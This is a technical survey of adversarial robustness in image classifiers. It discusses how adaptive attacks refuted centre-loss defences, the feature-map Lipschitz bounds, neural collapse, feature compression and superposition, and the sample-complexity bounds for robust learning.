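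Accuracy under attack depended heavily on the attacker's effort. It was 36.0% after 10 attack steps and 24.8% after 50, although Pang and colleagues found little further change at 100 or 200 steps. Under an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, accuracy fell from 57% to 37% as the number of samples per estimate rose from 128 to 8,192.

### The accuracy left after re-evaluation

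Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined 13 published defences, including the centre loss, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. For the centre loss on CIFAR-10, their attack reduced accuracy to below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031, essentially the same as for a network with no defence.

Their general explanation is that the softmax cross-entropy loss is hard for an attacker to optimise when the scores are very far apart. In the network they tested, the highest score was typically near 0 and the others near −200. This gap is roughly what one would expect, since the squared distance between two centres is 222.

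An untargeted attack tries to increase the loss −log p_y, where p_y is the predicted probability of the true class. The derivative of this loss with respect to the true class's score is −(1 − p_y). In the 2018 network, a feature vector at its class centre scores 111 points higher for the true class than for any other, so 1 − p_y is about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁸, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The attack then has no gradient to follow and leaves the image nearly unchanged, even if the decision boundary is close.

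A targeted attack minimises −log p_t for some other class t. The derivative with respect to that class's score is −(1 − p_t), which is close to −1 when p_t is tiny, so the attack still has a gradient to follow. This probably explains both warning signs in the 2018 results: the untargeted attacks barely worked at any budget, and the targeted attack worked better. Rescaling the scores can widen the gaps between them without moving the decision boundary, so large score gaps don't imply large margins.

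The explanation is less complete for the 2019 results. Both papers start from an accuracy of about 24%, but they disagree about how thorough the tests behind it were. Pang and colleagues describe attacks they had adapted to the centre loss, while Tramèr and colleagues write that the original evaluation relied on cross-entropy and included no adaptive analysis.

A separate evaluation supports the lower figure. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks on each image and counts an error if any of them succeeds. For a network with the centre loss, accuracy was 89.48% under the attack based on cross-entropy and 0.00% under the full ensemble at the same budget. Overestimates were common at the time. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of the 49 models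 in the paper's main comparison.

### Which claims survive

The bound on the distance between centres is geometrically correct. Fixed centres reduced standard accuracy only slightly in the 2019 tests, where the 2018 method reached 92.4%, half a percentage point below softmax. These tests also provide evidence about the efficiency explanation, because fixing the weights removes all estimation error from the head, yet standard error did not improve and robust error remained close to 100%. An inefficient head was therefore probably not the main cause of either error in these networks, although changing the head also changes the features that the network learns.

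Re-evaluation refuted the claim that fixed centres make an ordinarily trained network robust. It is less clear whether the centre loss adds anything to adversarial training. Pang and colleagues reported 55.0% accuracy for the combination against perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with 53.9% for adversarial training with softmax. AutoAttack reduced the 55.0% to 43.48%, a drop about ten times the claimed advantage. An earlier adversarially trained network without the centre loss had 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack and higher accuracy on unperturbed images, but it had a different architecture. Neither re-evaluation tested the matching softmax network, so the comparison remains unresolved. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences of this kind made adversarial training less robust because the attack used in training was too weak.

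The dispute over attacks did not concern the results on unequal classes, and later work has returned to the idea. Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, study datasets in which the largest class has 100 times as many training images as the smallest. They use adversarial training and add a penalty that pulls the head's weights towards a simplex without fixing them there. A second penalty discourages adversarial examples whose features stray too far from those of their class. They report higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack than earlier methods on three datasets. Because the method includes adversarial training, these results are not evidence that the simplex provides robustness on its own.

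Their theory also contains a condition that the 2018 argument lacked. They assume that features have length 1 and that an input perturbation of size ε moves the feature vector by at most Kε. If θ is the smallest angle between two classes' weight vectors, their theorem guarantees an unchanged label whenever

ε < sin(θ/2) / K.

For a simplex with ten classes, sin(θ/2) is 0.745, which is the 2018 bound for centres of length 1. The guarantee makes sense for a feature vector that lies on its class's weight vector, but it cannot hold for every input, because a tiny perturbation can move features right next to a boundary across it. Xian and colleagues also give a version based on each input's score margin, which avoids this problem. Both versions depend on the feature map's K, and a large K can make the guaranteed budget negligible even when the centres are as far apart as possible.

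## How the feature map limits what a head can do

The size of the perturbation an attacker needs depends on how far the feature vector is from a decision boundary and how far the feature map moves that vector when the input changes. In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) combined the two distances in one condition and measured both in trained networks.

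### From feature margin to input margin

Let g be the feature map, and suppose the network gives input x its correct label y. The score of class y exceeds that of another class j by f_y(x) − f_j(x). When a perturbation δ moves the feature vector from g(x) to g(x + δ), this lead changes by

⟨w_y − w_j, g(x + δ) − g(x)⟩.

By the ℓ2 case of Hölder's inequality, the change is at most ‖w_y − w_j‖₂ · ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ in absolute value. The label therefore stays the same as long as

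‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ < m, where m = min over j ≠ y of [f_y(x) − f_j(x)] / ‖w_y − w_j‖₂.

The number m is the feature margin, the distance from g(x) to the nearest boundary. Now let K be the largest factor by which the map stretches any perturbation within the budget, so that ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ K‖δ‖₂. This K is the map's local Lipschitz constant. A perturbation that changes the label must satisfy K‖δ‖₂ ≥ m, which means that

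input margin ≥ m / K.

In the network with ten fixed class centres, a feature vector at its own centre has a margin of 7.45. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 the ℓ2 length of a perturbation can reach √3072 · 8/255, or about 1.74. The inequality guarantees the label only if K is below 7.45/1.74, or about 4.3. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the centre-loss network with nearly the same budget, so K must have been at least about 4.3 for any image whose features started at its class centre and whose label changed.

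Placing the centres ten times as far apart would raise the margin m to 74.5. The simplest way for the network to reach the new centres is to multiply the output of its feature map by ten, but this also multiplies K by ten and leaves m/K unchanged. Any map that sends images x and x′ from two classes to their respective centres, which are 2m apart, must have a K of at least 2m/‖x − x′‖₂. The guaranteed margin m/K is therefore at most half the distance between the two images, whatever the scale of the features.

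An input is not necessarily vulnerable when K is large, because the map may stretch it most in a direction parallel to the boundary.

### Linear heads on frozen features

Freezing the feature map and fitting a new head makes it easier to separate their effects. Nern and colleagues froze the feature maps of two adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, one trained on CIFAR-100 and the other on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They then fitted linear heads for new tasks without using adversarial examples.

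With the CIFAR-100 network, the new head for CIFAR-10 was 70.9% accurate, and 42.2% accurate under an attack with a budget of 8/255. Only 13.4% of the test images met the condition for a guaranteed label. All of these withstood the attack, but about two thirds of the images that withstood it did not meet the condition, so the inequality is quite conservative. Meeting the condition also does not certify a label here, because Nern and colleagues estimated the largest feature shift with an attack, which could have missed a larger one.

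They then retrained the whole network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy rose to 94.2%, but accuracy under attack fell to 3.9%. The largest feature shift the attack could cause, averaged over images, grew from 0.98 to 8.93.

The ImageNet network shows how much K can vary from one set of images to another. The next table gives its average feature shift and accuracy under attack, first with the feature map frozen and then after the whole network is trained further in the ordinary way. The Intel images are photographs of landscapes and buildings, and Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images of clothing.

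| Images | Shift, frozen map | Accuracy under attack, frozen map | Shift, retrained map | Accuracy under attack, retrained map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 2.7 | 85.3% | 3.9 | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 15.8% | 9.8 | 44.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 0% | 5.1 | 73.9% |

The budget was 1/255 on images enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels, which again allows an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. With the frozen map, the average K was therefore at least 1.6 on the Intel photographs and at least 31 on Fashion-MNIST, even though the map's weights were the same. Nern and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the new images are from those the network was trained on.

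Ordinary retraining removed most of the CIFAR-100 network's robustness but made the ImageNet network much more robust on two datasets. In the table, accuracy under attack falls almost steadily as the feature shift grows, however the feature map was trained. This pattern is less consistent for the CIFAR-100 network. All the figures come from a 20-step attack, and a stronger attack might reduce accuracy further.

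Nern and colleagues also argue for a penalty on the head's weights, because it narrowed the gap between ordinary and adversarial loss. For the CIFAR-10 head on the CIFAR-100 network, the gap fell from 0.74 to 0.46. A smaller gap is weak evidence that robust error improved, since shrinking all the weights and offsets by the same factor can narrow the gap without moving any decision boundary.

*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) compared ordinary and adversarial training on new tasks, starting from a robust pretrained network. When only the linear head was trained, adversarial training contributed 13% of the final robustness, and the rest came from pretraining. Adversarial training contributed 78% with visual prompt tuning, which changes a frozen network's features by adding a few trainable inputs. Prompt tuning also has very few trainable parameters, so the small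 number of weights in a linear head is probably not the main reason adversarial training helps it so little.

### Neural collapse

An ordinarily trained network tends to form a simplex even when nobody fixes the class centres. If training continues after the network classifies every training image correctly, the feature vectors of each class cluster more tightly around their mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach a simplex, and the head's weight vectors line up with them. The network then in effect picks the class whose mean is nearest to the image's feature vector. Vardan Papyan and colleagues described this pattern in 2020 and named it neural collapse.

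Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, showed why training leads to the simplex. They treated the feature vector of each training image as a free variable, as if the feature map could produce any vector for any image. With the cross-entropy loss and a penalty on large weights and features, they proved that the simplex is the only arrangement with the lowest loss. At every other point where the gradient is zero, the loss still decreases in some direction, so there are no worse local minima where an optimiser could get stuck.

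They also fixed the head of a ResNet18 image network as a simplex and cut the number of features to the number of classes. This saved over 20% of the memory without reducing test accuracy. The result is consistent with the small effect of fixed centres on standard error, because with balanced classes the softmax network was already moving toward a similar arrangement. But the analysis doesn't apply to robustness, because it leaves out the inputs an attacker would perturb.

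In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked networks that had reached neural collapse. They trained two image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs, well past perfect training accuracy. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 barely changed the simplex formed by the class means. An adversarial attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 reduced accuracy to almost zero, even on the training images, and the simplex disappeared when Su and colleagues grouped the perturbed images by their true labels.

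When Su and colleagues grouped the perturbed images by the labels the network now gave them, much of the structure came back. The features of each group pointed in nearly the same direction as the ordinary features of the class it was mistaken for, which they call cluster leaping. This is somewhat surprising because an untargeted attack only tries to increase the loss for the true class, and it could do that without bringing the features close to another class mean. In a simplex, the boundary is halfway between two class means, so features that land near the next mean have moved about twice as far as the attack required.

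Cluster leaping is a problem for every head, including nonlinear ones. If a perturbed truck and an unperturbed ship have the same feature vector, any head must give them the same label and will misclassify at least one. In these networks, the perturbed clusters did not exactly match the unperturbed ones, since the perturbed clusters were looser and their means had unequal lengths. A different head might therefore separate some perturbed images from unperturbed ones, at least until an attacker adapted to it.

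Adversarially trained networks collapsed too. Their features for ordinary and perturbed training images formed two simplices that coincided, although the perturbed features were more spread out. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's predictions on ordinary and perturbed images, produced robust networks with no simplex. Their measures of collapse were about ten times further from the ideal values.

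These results are hard to explain by the geometry of the head. A simplex occurs both in networks that fail on nearly every attacked training image and in networks that withstand the same attack, and TRADES achieves robustness without one. The first two kinds of network differ in how far the feature map lets a perturbation move the features. These findings concern training images, though. Neural collapse does not carry over fully to test images, and Su and colleagues found that it carries over even less after robust training.

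They also looked at where in the network the perturbation grows. In the ordinarily trained networks, classifying images by the nearest class mean in the features of an early layer still labelled about 40% of the adversarial examples correctly. That figure overstates the robustness of the early layers, because the attack targeted the network's final output. It is still consistent with the perturbation growing gradually, since the stretching factors of successive layers can multiply. Ten layers that each stretch a perturbation by a factor of 1.2 could stretch it by a factor of 6.2 in total, more than the 4.3 that the guarantee allows.

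### Feature compression

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) propose in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* that trained networks are so sensitive because they base their answers on only a few directions in the input. On this account, an attacker only needs to change those few.

The main example has 2^d inputs of the form x = Az, where z is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1, and A is a d × d matrix of independent standard normal numbers. The label is the last entry of z. Changing that entry alone moves x by twice the last column of A, a distance of about 2√d. With high probability, any two inputs from different classes are at least a fixed multiple of √d apart. A rule that picks the class of the nearest data point can therefore tolerate perturbations whose length is proportional to √d.

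Gao and colleagues compare this rule with a linear network that outputs exactly +1 or −1 on every input. Its score cannot depend on the first d − 1 entries of z, so its weight vector must be perpendicular to the first d − 1 columns of A. Only one line in d dimensions meets this requirement. Let q be a unit vector along it, and let r be the component of the last column along q. The score for class +1 is then

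⟨q, x⟩ / r,

and by the margin formula every input is at a distance of |r| from the boundary. The last column has a length of about √d, but r is a single standard normal number, so |r| is usually below 1 however large d is. The network's robustness is therefore smaller than the best possible by a factor proportional to √d. At the size of a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55.

The network compresses its input by ignoring d − 1 directions, so it has to stretch the remaining one to separate the classes, which are much closer together along it. Its weight vector has length 1/|r|, which is typically above 1. A score that used the full length of the last column could get the same separation with a weight vector of length about 1/√d.

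The example also shows that a network can be fragile without any estimation error. The 2^d inputs are the whole population, and the network classifies all of them correctly, so neither more samples nor a more efficient estimator would help. The network is fragile because a linear score is too inflexible, as in the four-pixel images of Fawzi and colleagues. The nearest-point rule it is compared with is nonlinear.

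Gao and colleagues also use their examples to argue that fragility is more than the gap between random and worst-case perturbations. The network and the nearest-point rule each tolerate random noise about √d times as long as its own shortest harmful perturbation, yet the nearest-point rule is far more robust.

For nonlinear networks, the result is local. An attacker may want to use a small perturbation to change two class scores as much as a small step from one class towards the other would. To a first approximation, the attacker needs only the part of that step that lies in the plane of the two score gradients. If the gradients and the step have random directions, this part is about √(2/d) times as long as the whole step, where d is the number of input values. For 3,072 pixel values, that is 2.6% of the step's length. A trained network's gradients are not random, so this figure illustrates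 the effect but is not a prediction for real images.

The experiments support the linear theory, with one exception. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained ten linear networks with d = 12 to perfect training accuracy in *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*, a shorter version of the paper. They compared the predicted and actual compression ratios, where a smaller ratio means that a smaller perturbation is enough for an attack. The two differed by less than 0.05 in nine networks. In the tenth, the predicted ratio was 0.07 and the actual ratio was 0.78, because the trained weights did not have the form the theorem assumes. Evidently, a network can reach perfect accuracy on such data without compressing as strongly as predicted. They also report similar compression in nonlinear networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet.

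### Superposition

A network could also be fragile because it packs too much information into too few dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, studied networks that represent more properties of the input than they have dimensions. Work in this area calls these properties features, but "concepts" avoids confusion with the coordinates of the feature vector. If each concept i has its own direction v_i of length 1 and is present with strength a_i, reading out concept j gives

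a_j + sum over i ≠ j of a_i⟨v_i, v_j⟩.

The sum is interference, which is zero if all the directions are perpendicular. More than m directions in m dimensions cannot all be perpendicular, but interference stays small when an ordinary input contains only a few concepts. An attacker, however, can change many concepts at once. If 100 other concepts each overlap with concept j by 0.1, changing all of them by 0.05 shifts the readout by 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same accumulation of small changes for pixels.

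For a linear map, packing also sets a minimum for K. Suppose each of M input coordinates carries one concept, and the map sends each concept to a unit vector in m dimensions. The squared stretching factors along the map's m principal directions add up to M, so the largest is at least M/m and K is at least √(M/m). With 100 concepts in 20 dimensions, K is at least 2.2, compared with 1 for perpendicular vectors.

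Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 concepts into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They varied how often the concepts appeared, because networks pack more concepts into each dimension when the concepts are rarer. The damage an attacker could do to the reconstruction rose with the number of concepts per dimension, except for a dip where pairs of concepts shared a dimension in opposite directions.

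Adversarial training in turn reduced the packing of concepts. In the pair of networks Gorton and Lewis examined in detail, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the adversarially trained one. Many robust networks withstood attacks better than expected from their degree of packing, which suggests that the arrangement of the concepts matters as well as their number.

The evidence from real image networks is less direct, because nobody can yet adjust superposition in one and observe the effect. Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders to ResNet18 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet at several budgets. A sparse autoencoder tries to rebuild a layer's activity from a few active directions. Reconstruction was better for the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They could not think of another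 cause, but adversarial training may instead leave activity that varies along fewer directions, which would make it easier to reconstruct.

In the last stage of the network, an iterative attack raised the average number of active directions from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack raised it only to 128. Without a comparison with random noise, it is unclear how much of the increase is specific to attacks.

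Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. *Toy Models of Superposition* was more tentative about its role in practice, and Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, claim only that it is sufficient to cause them. They trained small linear classifiers on artificial data where they could recompute the true class after every perturbation, and counted an attack only if that class stayed the same. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no such attack. With about a third as many dimensions, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched those calculated from the overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

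When certain concepts tended to occur together in the training data, networks with different random starting weights learned nearly the same overlaps, and 98% of the attacks on one network also worked on another. When the concepts were independent, only 5% transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the head of a vision transformer. They tested whether the overlaps between the head's weight vectors predicted how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. In networks without a narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

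These correlations describe the pattern of an attack, not the perturbation size it needs, so they do not show how much of the robust error comes from superposition. Attacks still succeeded in the ten-dimensional networks, where the overlaps predicted very little. Neural collapse explains the low correlation because it arranges the classes in a simplex. Every other class then overlaps equally with the original and the target class, so the two effects on its score cancel. The average overlap in those networks was 0.12, close to the 0.11 of a perfect ten-class simplex.

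A head with many classes may be unable to avoid interference. ResNet18 has 512 features for 1,000 ImageNet classes, but a simplex for that many classes needs 999 dimensions, so some interference in the head is unavoidable. In a collapsed ten-class network, any superposition that makes the network fragile must be in earlier layers, where researchers have to infer the concepts with tools such as sparse autoencoders.

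## How many more samples robust accuracy requires

Schmidt and colleagues studied the effect of sample size without a learned feature map, using two artificial distributions on which one training example can be enough to reach a low standard error. They then calculated how many examples are needed to reach a low robust error.

### The Gaussian model

In the first distribution, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given y, the input x has d independent normal coordinates with mean vector yμ and standard deviation σ. The vector μ, which the learner does not know, has length ‖μ‖₂ = √d, so a typical coordinate of μ is about 1 in size.

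The averaging classifier multiplies each training input by its label and takes the mean,

w = (y₁x₁ + … + y_nx_n) / n,

and then predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩. This is LDA for a learner who knows that the classes are equally common and that their covariance is spherical. It therefore already has the advantage that Efron found in modelling the inputs.

Each weight equals the true mean plus noise with a standard deviation of σ/√n. For a new input, the score y⟨w, x⟩ has a mean of about d and a standard deviation of about σ√(d(1 + σ²/n)). With one training example and σ well above 1, the mean is about √d/σ² standard deviations above zero. This ratio is large when σ is at most a small multiple of d^(1/4), the condition in the theorem by Schmidt and colleagues. Under that condition, one example gives a standard classification error of at most 1% with high probability, because the noise mostly cancels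 when summed over many dimensions, even though each weight may be almost pure noise.

An ℓ∞ attacker can stop the errors in the weights from cancelling. By the dual-norm formula, the attack lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, which adds up errors regardless of sign. When noise dominates the weights, their average absolute value is about 0.8σ/√n, so the attack lowers the score by about 0.8εσd/√n. A typical score before the attack is d, so it stays positive only if n is greater than about 0.64ε²σ². If σ is a fixed multiple of d^(1/4), then σ² is proportional to √d, and for fixed ε so is the required number of examples.

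The next table gives typical values for the averaging classifier with d = 10,000, a mean of 1 in every coordinate, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5. The mean score before the attack is about 10,000 in every row.

| Training examples | Average absolute weight | Score lost to the attack | Standard deviation of the score | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.07 | 20,300 | 2,550 | 0.005% | 100% |
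| 4 | 2.15 | 10,800 | 1,350 | about 0 | 71% |
| 9 | 1.56 | 7,800 | 970 | about 0 | 1% |
| 25 | 1.17 | 5,800 | 710 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 5,000 | 500 | about 0 | about 0 |

Trained on one example, the classifier makes about five mistakes per 100,000 unperturbed inputs, but an attacker can make it misclassify practically all inputs. With 25 training examples, the attack succeeds on about two in a billion inputs.

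The last row shows that the true weights are robust at this budget, so estimation error causes all the fragility in the rows above. Measuring standard error on test data would not reveal the problem, because it is already close to zero after one example. Most of the additional examples would not need labels, because the rule learned from one labelled example could label the others almost perfectly. *Robust Alignment* (2026) notes that unlabelled samples can replace labelled ones in robust learning.

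If ε is greater than the mean of 1, even the true weights fail, as in Zhao's example.

### What the two bounds guarantee

The averaging classifier provides an upper bound on the number of examples needed. Schmidt and colleagues prove that its robust error is at most 1%, with high probability, if

n ≥ 64ε²√d,

provided that σ is at most d^(1/4)/32 and ε lies between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. For smaller budgets, one example is enough. The proof follows the calculation above but replaces typical values with guaranteed ones. It first shows that w probably points close enough to μ, then limits the attacker's effect by using the fact that ‖w‖₁ is at most √d times ‖w‖₂. The chance that noise in a new input uses up the remaining margin then follows from the tail of the normal distribution.

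The lower bound applies to every learning algorithm, including nonlinear ones with unlimited computing power. Suppose nature draws the coordinates of μ independently from a standard normal distribution. The expected robust error is then at least ½(1 − 1/d) if

n ≤ ε²σ² / (8 log d).

When σ is a fixed multiple of d^(1/4), the right-hand side is proportional to ε²√d / log d, which matches the upper bound except for the logarithm and the constants.

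The proof considers what the training set reveals about μ. By Bayes' rule, the learner's best description of μ after n examples is a normal distribution centred on

m = n/(σ² + n) · w,

where w is the average from before. To this learner, a new positive input is a normal vector centred on m, and a new negative input is one centred on −m with the same covariance. If no coordinate of m is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract m from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, and no rule can separate them better than chance.

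The proof requires every coordinate of m to fit within the budget ε. Each coordinate has a standard deviation of √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of the d coordinates is very unlikely to exceed 2√(2 log d) standard deviations. The condition on n keeps that value below ε. The logarithm appears because the bound must cover the largest coordinate.

This attack uses one perturbation for each class. The attacker calculates these perturbations from the training data without looking at the classifier, so the attack works against every algorithm trained on the same examples. Schmidt and colleagues connect this to the observation that adversarial examples for one network often fool another. The 50% error in the bound cannot be raised much, because a classifier that always gives the same answer is correct on half the inputs under any attack.

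The two bounds determine how fast the required number of examples grows with d, but they constrain the number itself only loosely. With d = 10,000, ε = 1/4 and σ at the upper bound's limit of 0.31, the upper bound is 400 examples and the lower bound is less than a thousandth of one example. The worked example has a σ of 5, sixteen times that limit, yet the averaging classifier needed only about nine examples. The lower bound there is 0.085 examples, so it does not rule out an algorithm that is robust after one example.

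Such an algorithm exists if the learner has more information about μ. If it is given that all coordinates of the mean are equal, it can add up the coordinates of the first example and use the sign of the sum as the sign of every coordinate of the mean, which gives the true weights up to a scale factor. The lower bound averages over all possible directions of μ, and Schmidt and colleagues suggest prior knowledge of the direction as one way around it. The convolutional layers of an image network already build in some prior knowledge of this kind.

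The numbers also do not carry over directly to photographs. At CIFAR-10's dimension of 3,072, the upper bound never exceeds 222 examples, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The Gaussian model is at most evidence that robust learning on such data may need many times as many examples as standard learning, and it cannot be used to predict a particular number.

### A nonlinear step can remove the extra requirement

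The second distribution, the Bernoulli model, resembles black-and-white images. Each class has a pattern of d coordinates, each +1 or −1, and the two patterns are opposites. Each coordinate of an input matches its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ, independently of the others. One example is again enough for a standard error of at most 1% if τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4).

For linear rules, robustness has a similar price to that in the Gaussian model. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, for ε below 3τ, the expected robust error of any linear learner is at least ½ − γ when n is below a constant times

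ε²γ²d / log(d/γ).

When τ is close to d^(−1/4) and ε is of similar size, this is again about √d / log d. At a budget of 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, no matter how many training examples the learner has.

The nonlinear remedy is to round each coordinate before classifying, to +1 if it is at least zero and to −1 otherwise. A perturbation with ε below 1 cannot change the sign of a coordinate that starts at +1 or −1. Rounding therefore restores the original input exactly, and robust error equals standard error.

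Suppose d = 10,000 and each coordinate agrees with its class pattern 62.5% of the time, so τ = 0.125. A learner who uses one labelled example as the weight vector gets a mean score of 625 on new inputs, with a standard deviation of about 100, and misclassifies fewer than one in a billion unperturbed inputs. The absolute weights add up to 10,000, so an attacker with ε = 0.1 can lower the score by 1,000, which almost always causes a misclassification. The true weights have a mean score of 2,500 and withstand this attack, but they fail at ε = 0.5, where the attack lowers the score by 5,000. If the inputs are rounded before scoring, the weights from the single example withstand both attacks.

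With the right kind of rule, a learner needs only one example at both ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.5. Someone who tried only linear rules on these data would misread both results. At ε = 0.1 they would infer a shortage of data, because more examples help. At ε = 0.5 they would infer that the classes themselves are too close together, because no number of examples helps. A claim that robust accuracy needs more samples is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the rules the learner may choose from. In the Gaussian model, the lower bound covers all rules, so changing the kind of rule cannot remove the need for more samples.

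In more extreme cases from learning theory, adversarial learning can require arbitrarily more samples than ordinary learning, and for some sets of rules it requires infinitely many, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) cites a theorem by Omar Montasser and colleagues about a set of rules for which no learner restricted to that set can reliably pick a robust one. A learner that may also use rules outside the set can still succeed, just as a learner in the Bernoulli model does by adding a rounding step.

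*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* also considers a weaker goal, where the classifier must withstand all but a small share of the possible perturbations. It constructs sets of classification rules for which this goal needs only a constant number of samples, as ordinary learning does, while full robustness needs more samples to protect against the few remaining perturbations.

### Experiments with smaller training sets

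Schmidt and colleagues looked for the same gap in image networks. They trained networks, with and without adversarial training, on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (more than 600,000 photographs of house-number digits). Each subset had balanced classes and contained all the smaller subsets. They reported the best accuracy for each subset size and perturbation budget at test time.

On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy under attack took many more images than reaching the same accuracy without an attack. Only SVHN was large enough to show standard accuracy levelling off, which happened with far fewer images than accuracy under attack needed.

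In a separate comparison using the full training sets, an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 resisted attacks on almost all its training images, but its accuracy under attack was only 47% on test images. Its standard test accuracy was about 87%. On MNIST, accuracy under attack was around 90% on test images, close to that on training images.

The CIFAR-10 result is good evidence of overfitting, because the network has enough capacity to resist attacks on the 50,000 training images but fails to resist them on new ones. The result is weaker evidence that more data would solve the problem, since a network can memorise the neighbourhood of each training image even if no robust rule exists for the whole distribution.

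Another weakness of the curves for different subset sizes is that they compare the same accuracy with and without an attack, although the best achievable accuracy may differ between the two. If no classifier could exceed 60% accuracy under attack, a learner would need a great many images to get close to 60% robust accuracy but might need very few to reach 60% standard accuracy, even if both accuracies approached their own limits equally fast. Isolating sample complexity would require comparing excess errors, meaning how far each error is above its lowest possible value, and nobody knows the lowest possible robust error on these datasets. The attacks also used only 20 steps of projected gradient descent, so some of the robust accuracies may be too high.

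The experiments with thresholding give clearer support to the theory. In the MNIST network, Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer with two fixed copies of the image. For a pixel value x between 0 and 1, the copies contain

max(0, x − ε) and max(0, x − (1 − ε)).

Subtracting the second from the first gives 0 for a black pixel and 1 − 2ε for a white one, however an attacker with budget ε < ½ changes them, so later layers can recover the rounded image. With this layer, the networks needed significantly fewer training images to reach a given accuracy under attack. At ε = 0.1, the layer alone brought robustness close to the best results of the time.

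The original network could have learned a thresholding layer, so building one in only narrowed what the network could learn. Adversarially trained MNIST networks do learn similar filters, but they apparently need more data to do so. On CIFAR-10, where few pixels are close to black or white, thresholding made no significant difference.

### Newer bounds

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) measures the gap in excess error, which the image experiments could not do. It studies a simplified transformer that first trains on many related classification tasks. For a new task, the model receives a few labelled examples as part of its input and classifies the next one without changing its weights. The inputs are Gaussian, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget proportional to √d.

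Kumano compares standard and robust error with the lowest achievable value of each. To come within the same fixed distance of these minimums, standard prediction needs one labelled example and robust prediction needs a number proportional to √d. The gap found by Schmidt and colleagues therefore also appears with a different norm and a different kind of learner. It persists even after long training on related tasks, which might have been expected to supply the missing prior knowledge.

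In the same analysis, ordinary training with unlimited data reaches the lowest possible robust error only when the class mean is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, as it always is in the spherical model above. Otherwise its robust error stays above the minimum by a fixed amount, because the weights that minimise standard error differ from those that minimise robust error. In simulations with 100 dimensions, Kumano gave an ordinarily trained model 40,000 training tasks and 100,000 examples per task. Its robust error remained far above the minimum, while an adversarially trained model essentially reached it. Both models saw only unperturbed examples of the new task.

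*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) has a more favourable result, though it concerns running time. It assumes Gaussian inputs and rules with thin boundaries, meaning that at most a share Kr of the inputs lies within a distance r of the decision boundary. The labels need not follow any of these rules exactly, and the learner only has to get within α of the best one. The algorithm's running time is

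d^(Õ(K²/α⁴)),

where Õ hides constants and logarithms. This nearly matches an established result for learning without an attacker.

An algorithm cannot read more examples than its running time allows, so the bound also limits the sample size. It is still consistent with the √d gap. At K = 1 and α = 0.1, K²/α⁴ is already 10,000, and a bound with an exponent of that order is too loose to rule out an extra factor of √d.

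### When more data widens the gap

In the results so far, more data has always improved robust accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that more data can also widen the gap in test loss between an adversarially trained classifier and an ordinary one on unperturbed inputs.

The data are Gaussian, the loss is −y⟨w, x⟩, and the size of each weight is limited. With this loss, the learner can set each weight separately. Ordinary training multiplies each coordinate by the label, averages the result over the training data, and gives the coordinate the largest allowed weight with the sign of that average. Adversarial training does the same if the average is larger than ε in absolute value. Otherwise it sets the weight to zero, since an attacker could cancel the coordinate's contribution.

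Suppose one coordinate has a true mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and the budget is ε = 0.9. With very few examples, the ordinary and adversarial rules are both poor, and the gap between them is small. With more examples, the ordinary rule soon finds the right sign, but the adversarial rule still often discards this useful coordinate, because the sample average must be much more precise before it reliably exceeds 0.9. The gap peaks at roughly 20 examples and is still about two fifths of its peak at 400.

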